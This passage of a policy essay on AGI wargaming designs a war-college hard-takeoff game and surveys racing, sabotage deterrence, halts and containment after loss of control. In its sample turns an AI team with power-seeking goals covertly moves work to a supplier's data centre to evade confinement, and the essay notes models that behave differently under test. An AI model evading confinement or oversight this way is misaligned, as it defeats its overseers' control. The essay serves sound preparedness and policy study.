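Players may also give the sponsor what it seems to want. People who accept an invitation to an AGI exercise can guess that its organisers take AGI seriously. RAND's notetakers record capabilities and playbooks the government lacks, so a committee that thought the government was well prepared would give them little to write down. A useful baseline would be a game with the same attack but an ordinary criminal gang behind it. If committees in that game asked for the same playbooks, we would learn little about AI in particular from the requests.

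The usual reply is that designers use these games to find questions and gaps, not to make forecasts. Girven says RAND's series brings "structured feedback" to a field that is still mostly speculation, and RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* says its hundreds of simulations are meant to prepare policymakers, industry leaders and others. This answers much of the criticism about sample size, because a gap needs to appear only once for somebody to investigate it. The reply is less convincing when organisers treat players' behaviour as evidence. Girven also calls the series' reports a "growing body of evidence" about human reasoning, and the missing controls matter a good deal for that purpose.

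Sponsors can misuse even a modest result. In Bae's collection, Sterrett complains that many senior leaders want a wargame to be an "electronic oracle" that quickly passes or fails a plan. A commander who treats a takeoff game that way may spend money on whichever defence worked in one session.

The reply is strongest when people can check a finding outside the game. The 1933 game at Newport could influence American strategy after a single play because anyone could confirm that the southern Philippines had no suitable dry docks. The players in Robot Insurgency didn't know how to shut down the most dangerous machines, but officials could ask the manufacturers. Nobody can tell those officials whether a superhuman AI could talk a minister out of ordering a shutdown.

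## A hard-takeoff game that a war college could run

Every takeoff game needs a rule for how fast the AI improves. A short equation can serve as that rule, and changing one number in it turns a soft takeoff into a hard one.

### An equation for the pace

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines the level of AI software, A, as its efficiency, so A doubles when a developer can reach the same ability with half the computing power. By one simple measure, the training time needed to match the 2019 language model GPT-2, A rose about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, which is between nine and ten doublings.

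Now suppose AI takes over the research and the amount of hardware stays fixed. A simple assumption is that A grows at the proportional rate c × Aᵈ. The constant c sets the speed at the start, and d determines whether growth speeds up or slows down as the software improves.

Two opposing effects determine d. When A doubles, the same computers can do twice as much research labour, but this rarely doubles the pace of progress because researchers duplicate one another's work. The easy ideas also run out, so each further gain takes more effort. The value of d is the gain from extra labour minus the loss from harder ideas. If extra labour raises the pace by 52% at each doubling and harder ideas cut it by 24%, the pace still rises by about 15%, and d is 0.2.

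Each doubling then takes 2⁻ᵈ times as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, the schedule looks like this:

| d | 2nd doubling | 5th doubling | 10th doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 months | 11 days | 9 hours | 12 months |
| 0.2 | 5.2 months | 3.4 months | 1.7 months | 35 months |
| 0 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 60 months |
| −0.2 | 6.9 months | 10.4 months | 20.9 months | 121 months |

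A doubling time of six months is a modest starting speed, because Cunningham and colleagues assume that A has been tripling every year, which means doubling every seven or eight months.

No fixed turn length suits all four schedules. With d at 1 and three-month turns, the first doubling would take two turns, the second would take one, and the other eight doublings would all fall in the fourth. With monthly turns, A would still rise only twelvefold over the first eleven turns and then another 85-fold in the twelfth. With d at −0.2, the game would take 121 monthly turns. In the two-year turns of Intelligence Rising, the fastest takeoff would end halfway through the first turn, while the slowest would last five turns.

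The equation can't hold forever, because any d above 0 makes A infinite within a finite time (12 months if d is 1, about 46 if it is 0.2). Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that once AI can do AI research by itself, software could improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten before reaching effective limits. That is 20 to 53 doublings, so a game that ends after ten would not reach the limit. The estimate rests largely on guesses made in interviews. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one of its authors accepted that critics could fairly ask for a much wider range.

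Forethought counts each tenfold gain in efficiency as roughly one year of recent AI progress, because the effective computing power behind AI training has been rising about tenfold a year. A thousandfold gain, or ten doublings, would then equal about three years of progress, not a thousandfold gain in intelligence. Whether that could take AI from human level to far beyond it is a separate guess.

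### The evidence on d

Nobody has measured d directly, but Cunningham and colleagues have tried to work out whether it is above 0. They note that research effort and software efficiency have both been roughly tripling each year. On that evidence, effort must double for the next doubling of efficiency to take no longer than the last. AI can therefore sustain an acceleration by itself only if each doubling of efficiency at least doubles the effective research effort.

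To check this, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that the research institute Epoch AI builds from many tests. A doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points, so each point would have to raise research effort by about 15% to keep the research from slowing down. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive while its models gained 16 points. That is 9% a point, so a doubling of efficiency raises research effort by a little under half. The fourfold figure is probably too high, since it comes from the engineers' own impressions. On these numbers d is below 0, and with fixed hardware the research would gradually slow down.

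Cunningham and colleagues don't expect the figure to stay at 9%, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

Hardware could still hold back a takeoff. By one estimate, about 90% of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and only 10% to the final training of its models. With fixed hardware, a million AI researchers would have to share the same machines as a thousand. Some improvements also help only in larger training runs, so a developer with no new chips could discover them and be unable to use them. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a report by the economist Phil Trammell on limits to working in parallel, which could delay a takeoff even after AI does all the research. If each experiment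 depends on the result of the last, extra researchers have to wait for that result too.

AI may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose training a model has two stages that each cost 1, and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper while the other stays the same. The total cost falls from 2 to 1.01, so A has not quite doubled. Such progress, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt, could look like the start of a takeoff and then stall.

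The equation also leaves out hardware improvements. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, treats software as only one of three feedback loops. But a loop that depends on new factories, or on revenue to pay for them, would take effect more slowly, so a one-year game can reasonably omit it.

Newer evidence has widened the disagreement. In a report of 5 November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic was making progress very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. Four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

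Five days later the AI Futures Project published its response. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone has raised the pace 1.7-fold. Even their most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, gave that less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Roughly, this means a company would rather have the AI and no human researchers than the best human researchers and no AI. One of their methods extends the calculation that Cunningham and colleagues made in September. The boost from each point on the Epoch index appears to be growing, and if it keeps growing linearly, the superhuman researcher arrives in July or December 2027, depending on how much AI was already helping a year ago. They wrote quickly and warn that the modelling may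 contain errors.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam examines the same question using data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He finds that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than the benchmark trends imply. From June to October, the length of tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than those trends or *AI 2027* would predict. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable detail, so he and METR are partly describing different companies.

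The two camps are also measuring different things. METR's estimate measures the pace at a company whose hardware and staff are growing, while d describes what the software would do without that growth. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can accelerate over time even while each improvement takes more work, as long as enough people or machines share the work. A new technique can also cause an acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A doubled pace is therefore compatible with d below 0, though it makes a positive d more plausible than it was in September.

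A designer doesn't have to settle how fast AI will progress. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He argues that a plan is bad if it assumes more time than that or has no fallback if events take longer. A game can test for both mistakes if the staff keep the pace secret from the players.

### The rules

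The design below is an illustration, and its numbers are invented so that players can dispute them. Some of its mechanics come from the *REAIM War Game*, a Dutch educational game about ordinary military AI.

Before play, the director secretly draws one of four cards, which sets d to 1, 0.2, 0 or −0.2. The players know what is in the deck. Each card is equally likely to be drawn, which keeps the players uncertain about the value of d. These odds are not an estimate of how likely each value is in reality.

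The turns get shorter, much as they do in the Army War College's Taiwan game. If their length depended on the card, players could work out the card from the clock, so every session uses the same schedule:

| Turn | Length | A at the end if d is 1 | if d is 0.2 | if d is 0 | if d is −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 months | 4 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 46 days | 8 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
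| 4 | 23 days | 16 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 11 days | 32 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 6 days | 64 | 4.4 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| 7 | 3 days | 128 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| 8 | 34 hours | 256 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 9 | 17 hours | 512 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 9 hours | 1,024 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 3.7 |

With three of the cards, almost nothing happens in the last six turns, which cover about three weeks of game time.

Sixteen officers form four teams. Five play the government, including a defence secretary, a cyber commander and a legal adviser. Four run the developer, four lead a rival state, and three play the AI. The AI team draws a sealed card that sets its goals, which could be anything from loyal service to seizing power. Nobody else reads the card until the debrief.

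The AI team knows the exact value of A, but the human teams get only estimates from intelligence reports. For each report, the control team rounds A down to 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, then rolls a six-sided die. On a 1 or 2 the report is one step too low, on a 3 or 4 it gives the rounded value, and on a 5 or 6 it is one step too high. Each turn, the government gets one report, the developer gets two, and the rival gets one that is a turn out of date.

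Each turn, the human teams have 20 minutes to write up to two orders each. The AI team then reads the developer's orders and has ten more minutes. This combines two devices from the 2019 workshop at Carlisle. Adjudication takes another ten minutes. Teams may also send one another messages, including false ones.

de Nooijer and Stolk, in *REAIM War Game*, settle actions by argument and dice, much as a matrix game does. A facilitator sets the chance of success in steps of 10%, and a roll at or below that target on a ten-sided die succeeds. A near miss does less harm than a bad one. Teams also submit some orders in writing at their own risk, so a badly worded order can go wrong the way it would in life. All of this suits a takeoff game. The change here is that three outside experts replace the single facilitator. Each writes down a chance of success and a delay before hearing the others, and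 the control team uses the middle figures.

The equation gives the AI's speed but not its power over people, so the rules must link the two. The chance of success for an order meant to restrain the AI falls by ten percentage points for every full doubling of A between the start of the turn in which the team wrote the order and the day it takes effect. Once A reaches 16, the AI team may also announce a goal without explaining how it would achieve it, as the AI's player can in the AI Futures exercise, and the experts must still set a chance of success.

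### Turns 3 and 4

Suppose the director has drawn the card with d at 1. Turn 3 begins after nine months, with A at 4.

The government's report lists A at 4, which is correct, but the government still can't tell which card is in play. If it is the fastest card, the die gave a true reading. If it is any other card, A is between 2 and 4, and the report is one step too high. A true reading and a reading one step too high each have a one-in-three chance. The rival's old report lists A at 2, which is equally uninformative.

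The developer's two reports show 4 and 8. Only the fastest card could produce an 8 at this stage, so the developer knows that eight more doublings will follow within three months. The chief executive tells the government that progress is strong and that the staff are still checking the figures.

The government is uneasy and writes two orders. The first requires the developer to hand over its test records. The experts give this an 80% chance of success and a delay of 20 days. The die shows 5, so the records arrive. The second order confines the AI to a single data centre without outside connections. The experts estimate its chances at 60%, 70% and 80%, so the target is 70%. They put the delay at 60 days, because the government has no legal authority ready and several hospitals rely on the system.

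The instructions on the AI team's card are to finish its research and avoid interruption. The team has read the developer's preparations for the confinement, so it suggests moving some experiments to a supplier's data centre to save time, and the developer agrees without asking why.

Turn 4 lasts 23 days and begins with A at 8. The government has now read the test records and knows how fast the software is improving. It proposes to the rival that both countries stop. The rival's leaders suspect a trick to hold them back, because A is 2 in their new report, which describes the situation at the start of the previous turn. They ask for inspectors inside the American data centre. The government needs a week to agree on an answer.

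On day 14 of the turn, the confinement order takes effect. It was written for a system at level 4, but A is now almost at level 12. That is one full doubling and part of another, which lowers the target from 70% to 60%. The government rolls a 7 and fails by one. Because the miss is narrow, the experts rule that the main site is cut off but the supplier's connection stays open.

The same 7 would have succeeded with any other card, because A would not have doubled in those 60 days. It would also have succeeded with the fastest card if the government had prepared the order in advance and needed only 20 days, because A would then have been about 5. When turn 4 ends, A is 16, and the remaining six doublings will take 22 days.

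The debrief should start with the ten-point penalty, because it decided the roll. A player might reasonably say that cutting a cable works equally well whatever the software's level, or that the penalty should be far larger. The delay is easier to defend, because somebody can ask how long such an order would take.

### Staff, time and clearance

A full session needs about eight staff for the sixteen players: a director, the three experts, a clerk who keeps the spreadsheet, two notetakers and a messenger for the AI team. War colleges already run larger games. *Wargaming AGI Development*, an online essay that suggests adapting war-college games to AGI, describes one in which six student teams of about five fought three wars at once. The American side needed an extra player to act as the Joint Staff and coordinate the three wars. A takeoff game might need a similar coordinator once its turns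 last only hours.

The experts will be hardest to find. Together they have to understand AI research, computer security and emergency powers. A college should also choose people who disagree about d, because three experts who all expect a takeoff would probably give the AI team generous odds on everything it tries.

An unclassified version would use invented figures and intelligence reports, so it would be open to the many AI researchers who have no clearance and couldn't attend a classified game. A college that wanted to use real war plans or real intelligence about a rival would need a secure room and cleared experts. It could instead play the open version first and give the resulting questions to a small cleared group, which could compare the orders players wanted with the powers that exist. Neither version would give players access to company secrets, because a security clearance doesn't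 oblige a company to share anything, and Anthropic withheld its evidence for commercial reasons.

A college could play the two turns described above in two hours, which is long enough for officers to discover that they don't know who has the authority to order a data centre taken offline. A 15-minute briefing would bring the players to month nine, each turn would take 40 minutes, and the debrief would take the last 25.

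Two days would allow two complete games. Ten 40-minute turns take 6 hours and 40 minutes, a long working day. On the second day, the teams would swap roles and the director would draw a new card. Officers who had just lost to a fast takeoff would tend to expect another, so a slow card would test whether they could recognize a slow takeoff.

Over a term, a college could run enough sessions for a proper comparison. The essay on AGI games quotes a designer who has one group play a baseline game with current capabilities while another plays with new ones. A college could vary the confinement order the same way. In half the sessions, the government would have prepared the order and would need 20 days. In the other half, it would need 60. Everything else would stay the same, including the card, the AI's goals and a list of dice rolls drawn up beforehand. The experts couldn't attend every session,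 so they would set odds and delays for the most likely orders in advance.

If 320 officers played in seminars of sixteen, the college would get 20 sessions, ten of each version. That could reveal a large difference, such as nine out of ten governments acting before turn 5 with the prepared order and three out of ten without it. If the order made no difference, a gap that wide would still appear by chance about one time in fifty. To have an 80% chance of detecting a smaller difference, with 40% of governments acting before turn 5 in one version and 80% in the other, the college would need about 23 sessions of each version, or 46 in all.

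### What would count as a finding

The deck, the goal cards and the penalty largely determine how often the AI wins, and whether a takeoff happens in a session depends on the card, so neither result would be a finding.

The players' own decisions are better evidence. Notetakers could record which intelligence report first led a government to act, how long its players argued, and whether the developer shared what it knew. In the sample game, the developer had proof that the government lacked. If most players in the developer role withheld it, even with no money at stake, the college would have a reason to study what the law requires real companies to disclose.

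A college should give false alarms as much attention as missed takeoffs, because a government with a prepared order might stop more fast takeoffs but also shut down more harmless companies. To find out, the college would have to run the comparison again with a slow card. If the prepared order led governments to act just as often when d was 0, it would have made them quicker to act but no better at recognising a takeoff.

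Before claiming that an order works, the staff would have to check that it still works when the invented rules change. They could replay the recorded orders with penalties of zero, ten and twenty points. They could also test what Cunningham and colleagues call a narrow acceleration, in which AI becomes far better at tasks such as improving software but not at everything else. In the game, the AI team would get better odds on technical moves but not on attempts to persuade ministers. If preparing the order helped only under one set of assumptions, the college would have to attribute the benefit to its own rules.

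The experts' private estimates are worth keeping too. If they put the chance of isolating a data centre at 20%, 50% and 90%, their disagreement is more useful than the middle figure, and engineers could test part of it with a drill at a real site. Officials could also check the 60-day delay by asking government lawyers and the site's operator.

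## Whether any response would work

Whether a government could do anything about a hard takeoff depends largely on when it acts. Beforehand, it can race to build the AI first, threaten to sabotage a rival that tries to, or agree with the rival to stop or slow down. Once people have lost control of the AI, a government can only try to contain it. Strategists disagree about which of these could work, mostly because they disagree about how fast the AI would improve, whether anyone would notice in time, and what its goals would be.

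### Racing to be first

The case for racing rests on the belief that the winner will stay ahead. RAND calls this "decisive economic advantage", in which a country with better AI uses it throughout its economy, reinvests the profits and widens its lead until its rivals can no longer catch up through policy or competition.

In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers commissioned jointly with RAND, Sarah Kreps argues that faster AGI development could make relations between the great powers more stable. For example, it could shorten the period in which nobody knows what AGI can do. Governments are more likely to miscalculate when they are guessing about a rival's strength.

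The main objection to racing is that the winner may be unable to control what it has built. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing would make a catastrophe, including a nuclear one, much more likely and would reduce safety researchers' chance of succeeding. It also questions whether the winner would gain a decisive advantage. A government that fears a rival's dominance has as much reason to want an agreement that stops the rival as it has to race. In "The Manhattan Trap", summarised in the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman similarly argue that an AI race would be more dangerous than the nuclear one, because it could lead to war between great powers, loss of control and the weakening of liberal democracy.

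Supporters of racing reply that the rival may race anyway, in which case a country that holds back has simply given up the lead.

A hard takeoff makes both sides' arguments stronger. A game such as Two Moonshots can show whether players worry more about losing the race or losing control of the AI, but not which worry is better founded.

### When racing is the rational choice

Philip Root's game-theory paper for RAND examines why the United States and China might race even if both would be better off cooperating. In the simplest, single-round version, mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever its rival does. Root then adds possible "wonder weapons" from an AGI breakthrough, repeated rounds and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. Each addition makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when he includes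 dangers that build up and threaten both countries, such as misuse or an AI that pursues the wrong goals.

A separate RAND paper, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), gives an exact condition for restraint. In its model, two identical countries each choose once, at the same time, whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or to accelerate by neglecting safety. Exactly one country gets there first and receives a payoff of A, while the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by c, which represents the shared risk of catastrophe.

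Suppose A is 100, B is 20, x is 20% and c is 10. These numbers are invented, but they show how the model works. One country's expected payoffs are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 60 | 26 |
| Accelerate | 74 | 50 |

A country that accelerates alone has an 80% chance of getting 100 and a 20% chance of getting 20, for an expected value of 84, or 74 after subtracting the shared loss of 10. In this prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, so both accelerate and get 50 each, although they could have had 60 each.

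By accelerating alone, a country gains (0.5 − x) × (A − B) before the shared cost, which is 24 points here. Restraint can be stable only if c is larger than that. With c at 30, the payoffs become:

| | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 60 | 6 |
| Accelerate | 54 | 30 |

Neither country now gains by accelerating if both hold back, but if both are racing, a country that stopped alone would see its payoff fall from 30 to 6. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Two hunters would rather catch a stag together, but each will settle for a rabbit if he doubts that the other will help. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post, finds the same structure in nuclear deterrence, where each side refrains from attacking as long as it is confident that the other will also refrain.

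Under the payoffs in the second table, a country should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than 80% likely to do the same. That threshold is the 24-point gain divided by the shared loss of 30. If the shared loss were 240, the threshold would be 10%. Governments that believe a race would probably kill everyone therefore need very little trust in their rivals to stop, while those that see only a moderate danger need a great deal.

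These results depend on the assumption that the shared cost is the same whether one country races or both do, so that joining a rival who is already racing adds no danger. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may be wrong. If a second racer raised the cost from 30 to 60, a country facing a racing rival would get 6 by holding back and 0 by joining in, so it would hold back.

The prospects are worse in other models. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which countries race even though they expect racing to hurt them, because they expect to lose more if the rival finishes first. It concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they don't change these payoffs. The same situation can arise in the model by Abraham and colleagues. When c is 70, two racing countries each expect to lose 10 points, but one that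 stopped alone would expect to lose 34.

Companies can end up in the same position. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) argues that if the market is large enough, companies race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. In some circumstances, governments could reduce the danger by merging competitors, regulating resources, helping companies make binding commitments or setting up a cautious public developer.

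In another version of their model, Abraham and colleagues let AGI arrive in any of many rounds, and both countries earn something from ordinary AI until it does. With the numbers in the first table, if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, restraint is stable when cautious development earns at least about 1.6 points more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 80%, the difference has to be 56 points. A deal is therefore much easier to keep while AGI still seems distant. This is consistent with Intelligence Rising, where agreements that players rushed to draft late in the game did badly.

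A college could give players these payoffs and test whether they hold back when the model predicts they will. But estimates of the shared loss have to come from AI research. The model also assumes that both countries see the same risks, and the players in "Optimal China" found a deal hard to reach because their two governments saw different risks.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival

If neither government trusts the other to hold back, each could threaten to wreck the other's project. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a strategy of this kind in 2025 and called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

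The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* sets out an argument that a project to build superintelligence endangers other countries whether it goes well or badly. Its builders may lose control of the AI, or keep control and use it to dominate everyone else. Rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage the project, and knowing this may discourage a government from starting it. Sabotage could range from corrupting a training run by cyberattack to destroying a data centre. To keep such a standoff stable, according to the newsletter, countries would need clear rules for escalation, openness about their AI infrastructure, and data centres far from cities.

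MAIM's name deliberately echoes Mutual Assured Destruction, but the strategy depends on a constant readiness to strike first. Mazarr points out in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that Mutual Assured Destruction relied on each side's ability to strike back after an attack, which made striking first pointless.

Mazarr had already criticised the idea in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), written with his RAND colleagues Rehman and Mueller. In his later summary of their objections, he writes that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, so the threat isn't credible. Neither side would know exactly when to attack, because no obvious threshold separates a dangerous project from an ordinary one. A country that reached superintelligence before being attacked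 could also prevent the attack. Meanwhile, each side would grow more suspicious of the other, and a misunderstanding could start a war.

The argument about hundreds of targets is a stronger objection to missile strikes than to hacking. Hackers who corrupted one important training run might delay a project by months, though a backup could undo much of the damage, as with LING MAO in Cyber Surprise.

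The problem of knowing when to attack is harder to avoid. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that countries would find it harder to monitor each other's progress than the deterrence strategy assumes. Even METR, working inside Anthropic, could only estimate the company's pace very roughly, and a foreign spy agency would usually know less.

Even good intelligence could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 5 of every 100 suspicious projects are about to cause a takeoff, and analysts flag 90% of those but also 10% of the others. They would raise about 14 alarms, nine or ten of them false. A government that attacked after every alarm would usually attack a harmless project.

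MIRI's *Refining MAIM* tests the proposal against the usual conditions for deterrence. A government must tell its opponent clearly which action will bring a response, and it must commit credibly to a response that harms the opponent. MIRI concludes that MAIM in its current form does not meet all of them. An essay for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that deterrence can't stop a winner-take-all race, because leaders may fear losing their country's sovereignty more than they fear destruction.

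Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a superpower would not stand by while a rival turned its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They argue that threats of sabotage are likely whether or not anyone recommends them, so governments should try to make them less dangerous. The prediction is persuasive, and many players in Cyber Surprise did want to sabotage China's system. But even if governments would attack, the threat of attack might not prevent a race. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, notes that the argument also assumes that superintelligence leads to world domination. A government that doubts this has little reason to risk war over a training run.

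Sabotage would work best in a takeoff lasting a year or more, long enough for spies to confirm what was happening and leaders to exchange warnings. In the fastest version of the war-college game, the last six doublings take 22 days, so a government that needed a month to decide would strike too late. RAND's Breakwater already explores when countries might attack. A two-sided game can also test whether one team understands the other's warnings, but no game can test whether real spies would notice a takeoff, because the control team decides what the spies report.

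### Stopping or slowing down by agreement

MIRI proposes that governments stop developing superintelligence, under an international agreement that each side could verify. Unlike a race, a halt does not require anyone to know how to control a superintelligent AI. It also avoids much of the guesswork about an AI's motives, since even a small chance of a hostile superintelligence might justify not building one.

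Inspectors would need something they can count. Specialised chips in large data centres are a natural choice because they are scarce, expensive and use a lot of electricity. But software keeps improving. If its efficiency triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, a developer can match today's AI next year with a third of the computing power, and in two years with a ninth. A fixed limit on computing power would therefore permit more capable AI every year. To prevent that, governments would have to cut the limit by two-thirds annually or restrict research too. Restrictions on research would be harder to verify, because a new algorithm is much easier to hide than a data centre.

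Supporters can answer that an agreement only has to make a large secret project slow and risky, not catch every small violation. Abraham and colleagues cite proposals for an international body, modelled on Cold War arms control, with real-time access to the leading AI models and penalties for countries that cheat. In their model, the body would help mainly by raising each side's confidence that the other is holding back, to above 80% in the second table. Rivals may not trust each other that much, since somebody usually cheated on such agreements in Intelligence Rising.

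A halt would be harder to negotiate than a slowdown but probably easier to verify. Any project to train a very large model would violate a halt, whereas a slowdown would still allow such training, so inspectors would have to work out how fast each side is going, which METR found difficult even with a company's cooperation.

Slowing together still has the advantage that neither side has to give up the technology. Governments could start with small steps and add obligations as trust grows. Mazarr suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes and work together on dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. He admits that promises alone would not overcome the distrust between them.

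In September 2026, after President Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a regular dialogue about the technology, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Neither measure obliges either country to slow down. The next exchange was due by November.

The channel could still matter in a crisis. It resembles the private line to Beijing that RAND's players wanted in Robot Insurgency. But a message would help only if the recipient believed it, and a government that had lost control of an AI might be reluctant to say so. A college could test that reluctance by giving two teams such a channel and measuring how long a team waits to report its own accident.

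### After control is lost

If the AI has copied itself beyond its developer's computers, people could try to switch off the machines, cut the networks between them, destroy the electronics or use another AI to hunt it down. All of these options have serious drawbacks.

Switching off the machines works well if there are only a few. If a team has a 95% chance of shutting down each infected site, and the attempts are independent, it has a 36% chance of shutting them all down if there are 20 sites, and less than a 1% chance if there are 100. One surviving copy might be enough for the AI to start again, so finding it early could matter more than having a better way to shut it down.

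Cutting off the internet might stop an AI's copies from spreading and working together, but it would also disrupt essential services and hamper the officials managing the emergency. Copies already running on local machines could continue. If one country disconnected itself, an AI that had spread worldwide would still have computers elsewhere.

An electromagnetic pulse over a whole continent would probably require a nuclear explosion high above it. The pulse would also destroy uninfected equipment, and the launch could start a war if another nuclear power mistook it for an attack.

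A defensive AI would do much less collateral damage and could work as fast as its opponent, but people would have to trust it with wide access to their networks. More seriously, the escaped AI may be the most capable one in existence. A defender's AI might be only slightly behind in a soft takeoff, but after several weeks of a hard takeoff it could be too far behind to have any chance.

What the AI wants also affects whether people should fight it. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) sets out a simple game in which human authorities can trust an AGI or try to shut it down, and the AGI can cooperate or fight. If the AGI would do at least as well by fighting, no peaceful outcome is stable, because the authorities expect it to betray them and so have a strong reason to act first.

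People can't see the AI's payoffs, and their actions may change those payoffs. An AI that would have cooperated may have a reason to fight once it learns that somebody is about to shut it down. In the AI Futures exercise, the other players don't know which goals the AI's player has rolled, so the exercise can test how people act under this uncertainty, but it can't show which goals a real system would have.

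### Whether emergency plans help

Governments were poorly prepared in 2025 for an AI escaping human control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no agreement on which abilities could let an AI escape or what the best warning signs would be. Detection depended mainly on tests before release and on the developers' own monitoring, with few independent checks. A model might behave differently in a test than in ordinary use, and people could change or run open models without anyone watching.

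Companies had not agreed on when to raise the alarm, and there was no clear threshold for an emergency response. Ordinary security tools such as firewalls and malware detection would be essential but might not be enough. If an AI gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed, containment might fail altogether.

Somani and colleagues want developers to write procedures for raising the alarm, practise them regularly and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. They want governments to track computing resources, protect whistleblowers and consider making companies report incidents. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows why a duty to report has to come with better monitoring, since OpenAI could not have reported its agents before it knew they were responsible.

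Some researchers think such plans would be useless against a superintelligent AI. In a book that Zweibelson quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares claim that if anyone builds one with anything like current techniques, everyone will die. If they are right, only prevention would help. Their claim depends on the AI having goals incompatible with human survival and being capable enough to defeat any response. The attack on Hugging Face doesn't contradict them, because those agents were far from superintelligent. But it shows that some losses of control leave people time to respond, and nobody can know in advance that the next one will leave too little.

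*The Loss of Control Playbook* combines both views. It describes a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI has, or could acquire, enough ability, resources and access that a single malfunction could cause a disaster, and argues that society should delay entering that state for as long as possible. Organisations can help by restricting where they use advanced AI, which tools it has and what it may do without permission. A practical advantage of these limits is that they don't require a precise measurement of how capable the AI is.

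Once society is vulnerable, every change to the AI or its uses is another chance for something to go wrong. If the risk of disaster were only 1% a year, the chance of at least one in 50 years would still be about 40%. The playbook therefore calls for constant monitoring and emergency plans that people can carry out quickly.

An incomplete plan can be worthwhile even if it usually fails. If it would stop one takeoff in ten and takes little effort to prepare, the possible benefit easily justifies preparing it. This is the best reason for RAND's interest in playbooks.

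A more serious objection is that a plan might encourage governments to take bigger risks. In the second table of payoffs, restraint is stable because the shared loss of 30 exceeds the 24-point gain from accelerating alone. If officials believed that a new shutdown plan halved the loss to 15, racing would again be the better choice for each country. The plan might therefore make a catastrophe more likely, especially if it worked less well than officials thought.

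RAND could test for this effect with its Two Moonshots scenario. It would tell half the committees that the government has a tested plan for shutting down an escaped AI, and tell the others that it has none. If the first group recommended faster development more often, officials would have a reason to present such plans carefully. The game couldn't show whether the plan would work, but engineers could rehearse parts of it at a real data centre.

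### Whether military thinking fits the problem

The proposals so far mostly use familiar military ideas, such as deterrence, arms control and contingency planning. Zweibelson (2026) argues in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article for Marine Corps University Press, that conventional strategy can neither contain nor manage AGI. By AGI he means a system that greatly exceeds human abilities, usually called superintelligence.

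Many military theorists believe that technology changes how people fight while the nature of war stays the same. Zweibelson thinks this is more plausible when people fight people with tools that obey them. He thinks it becomes doubtful once a tool starts to understand war in ways its designers didn't expect and can't follow. He also warns against relying on people to cut off a rogue AI's power, because he sees this as hoping old strategies will still work.

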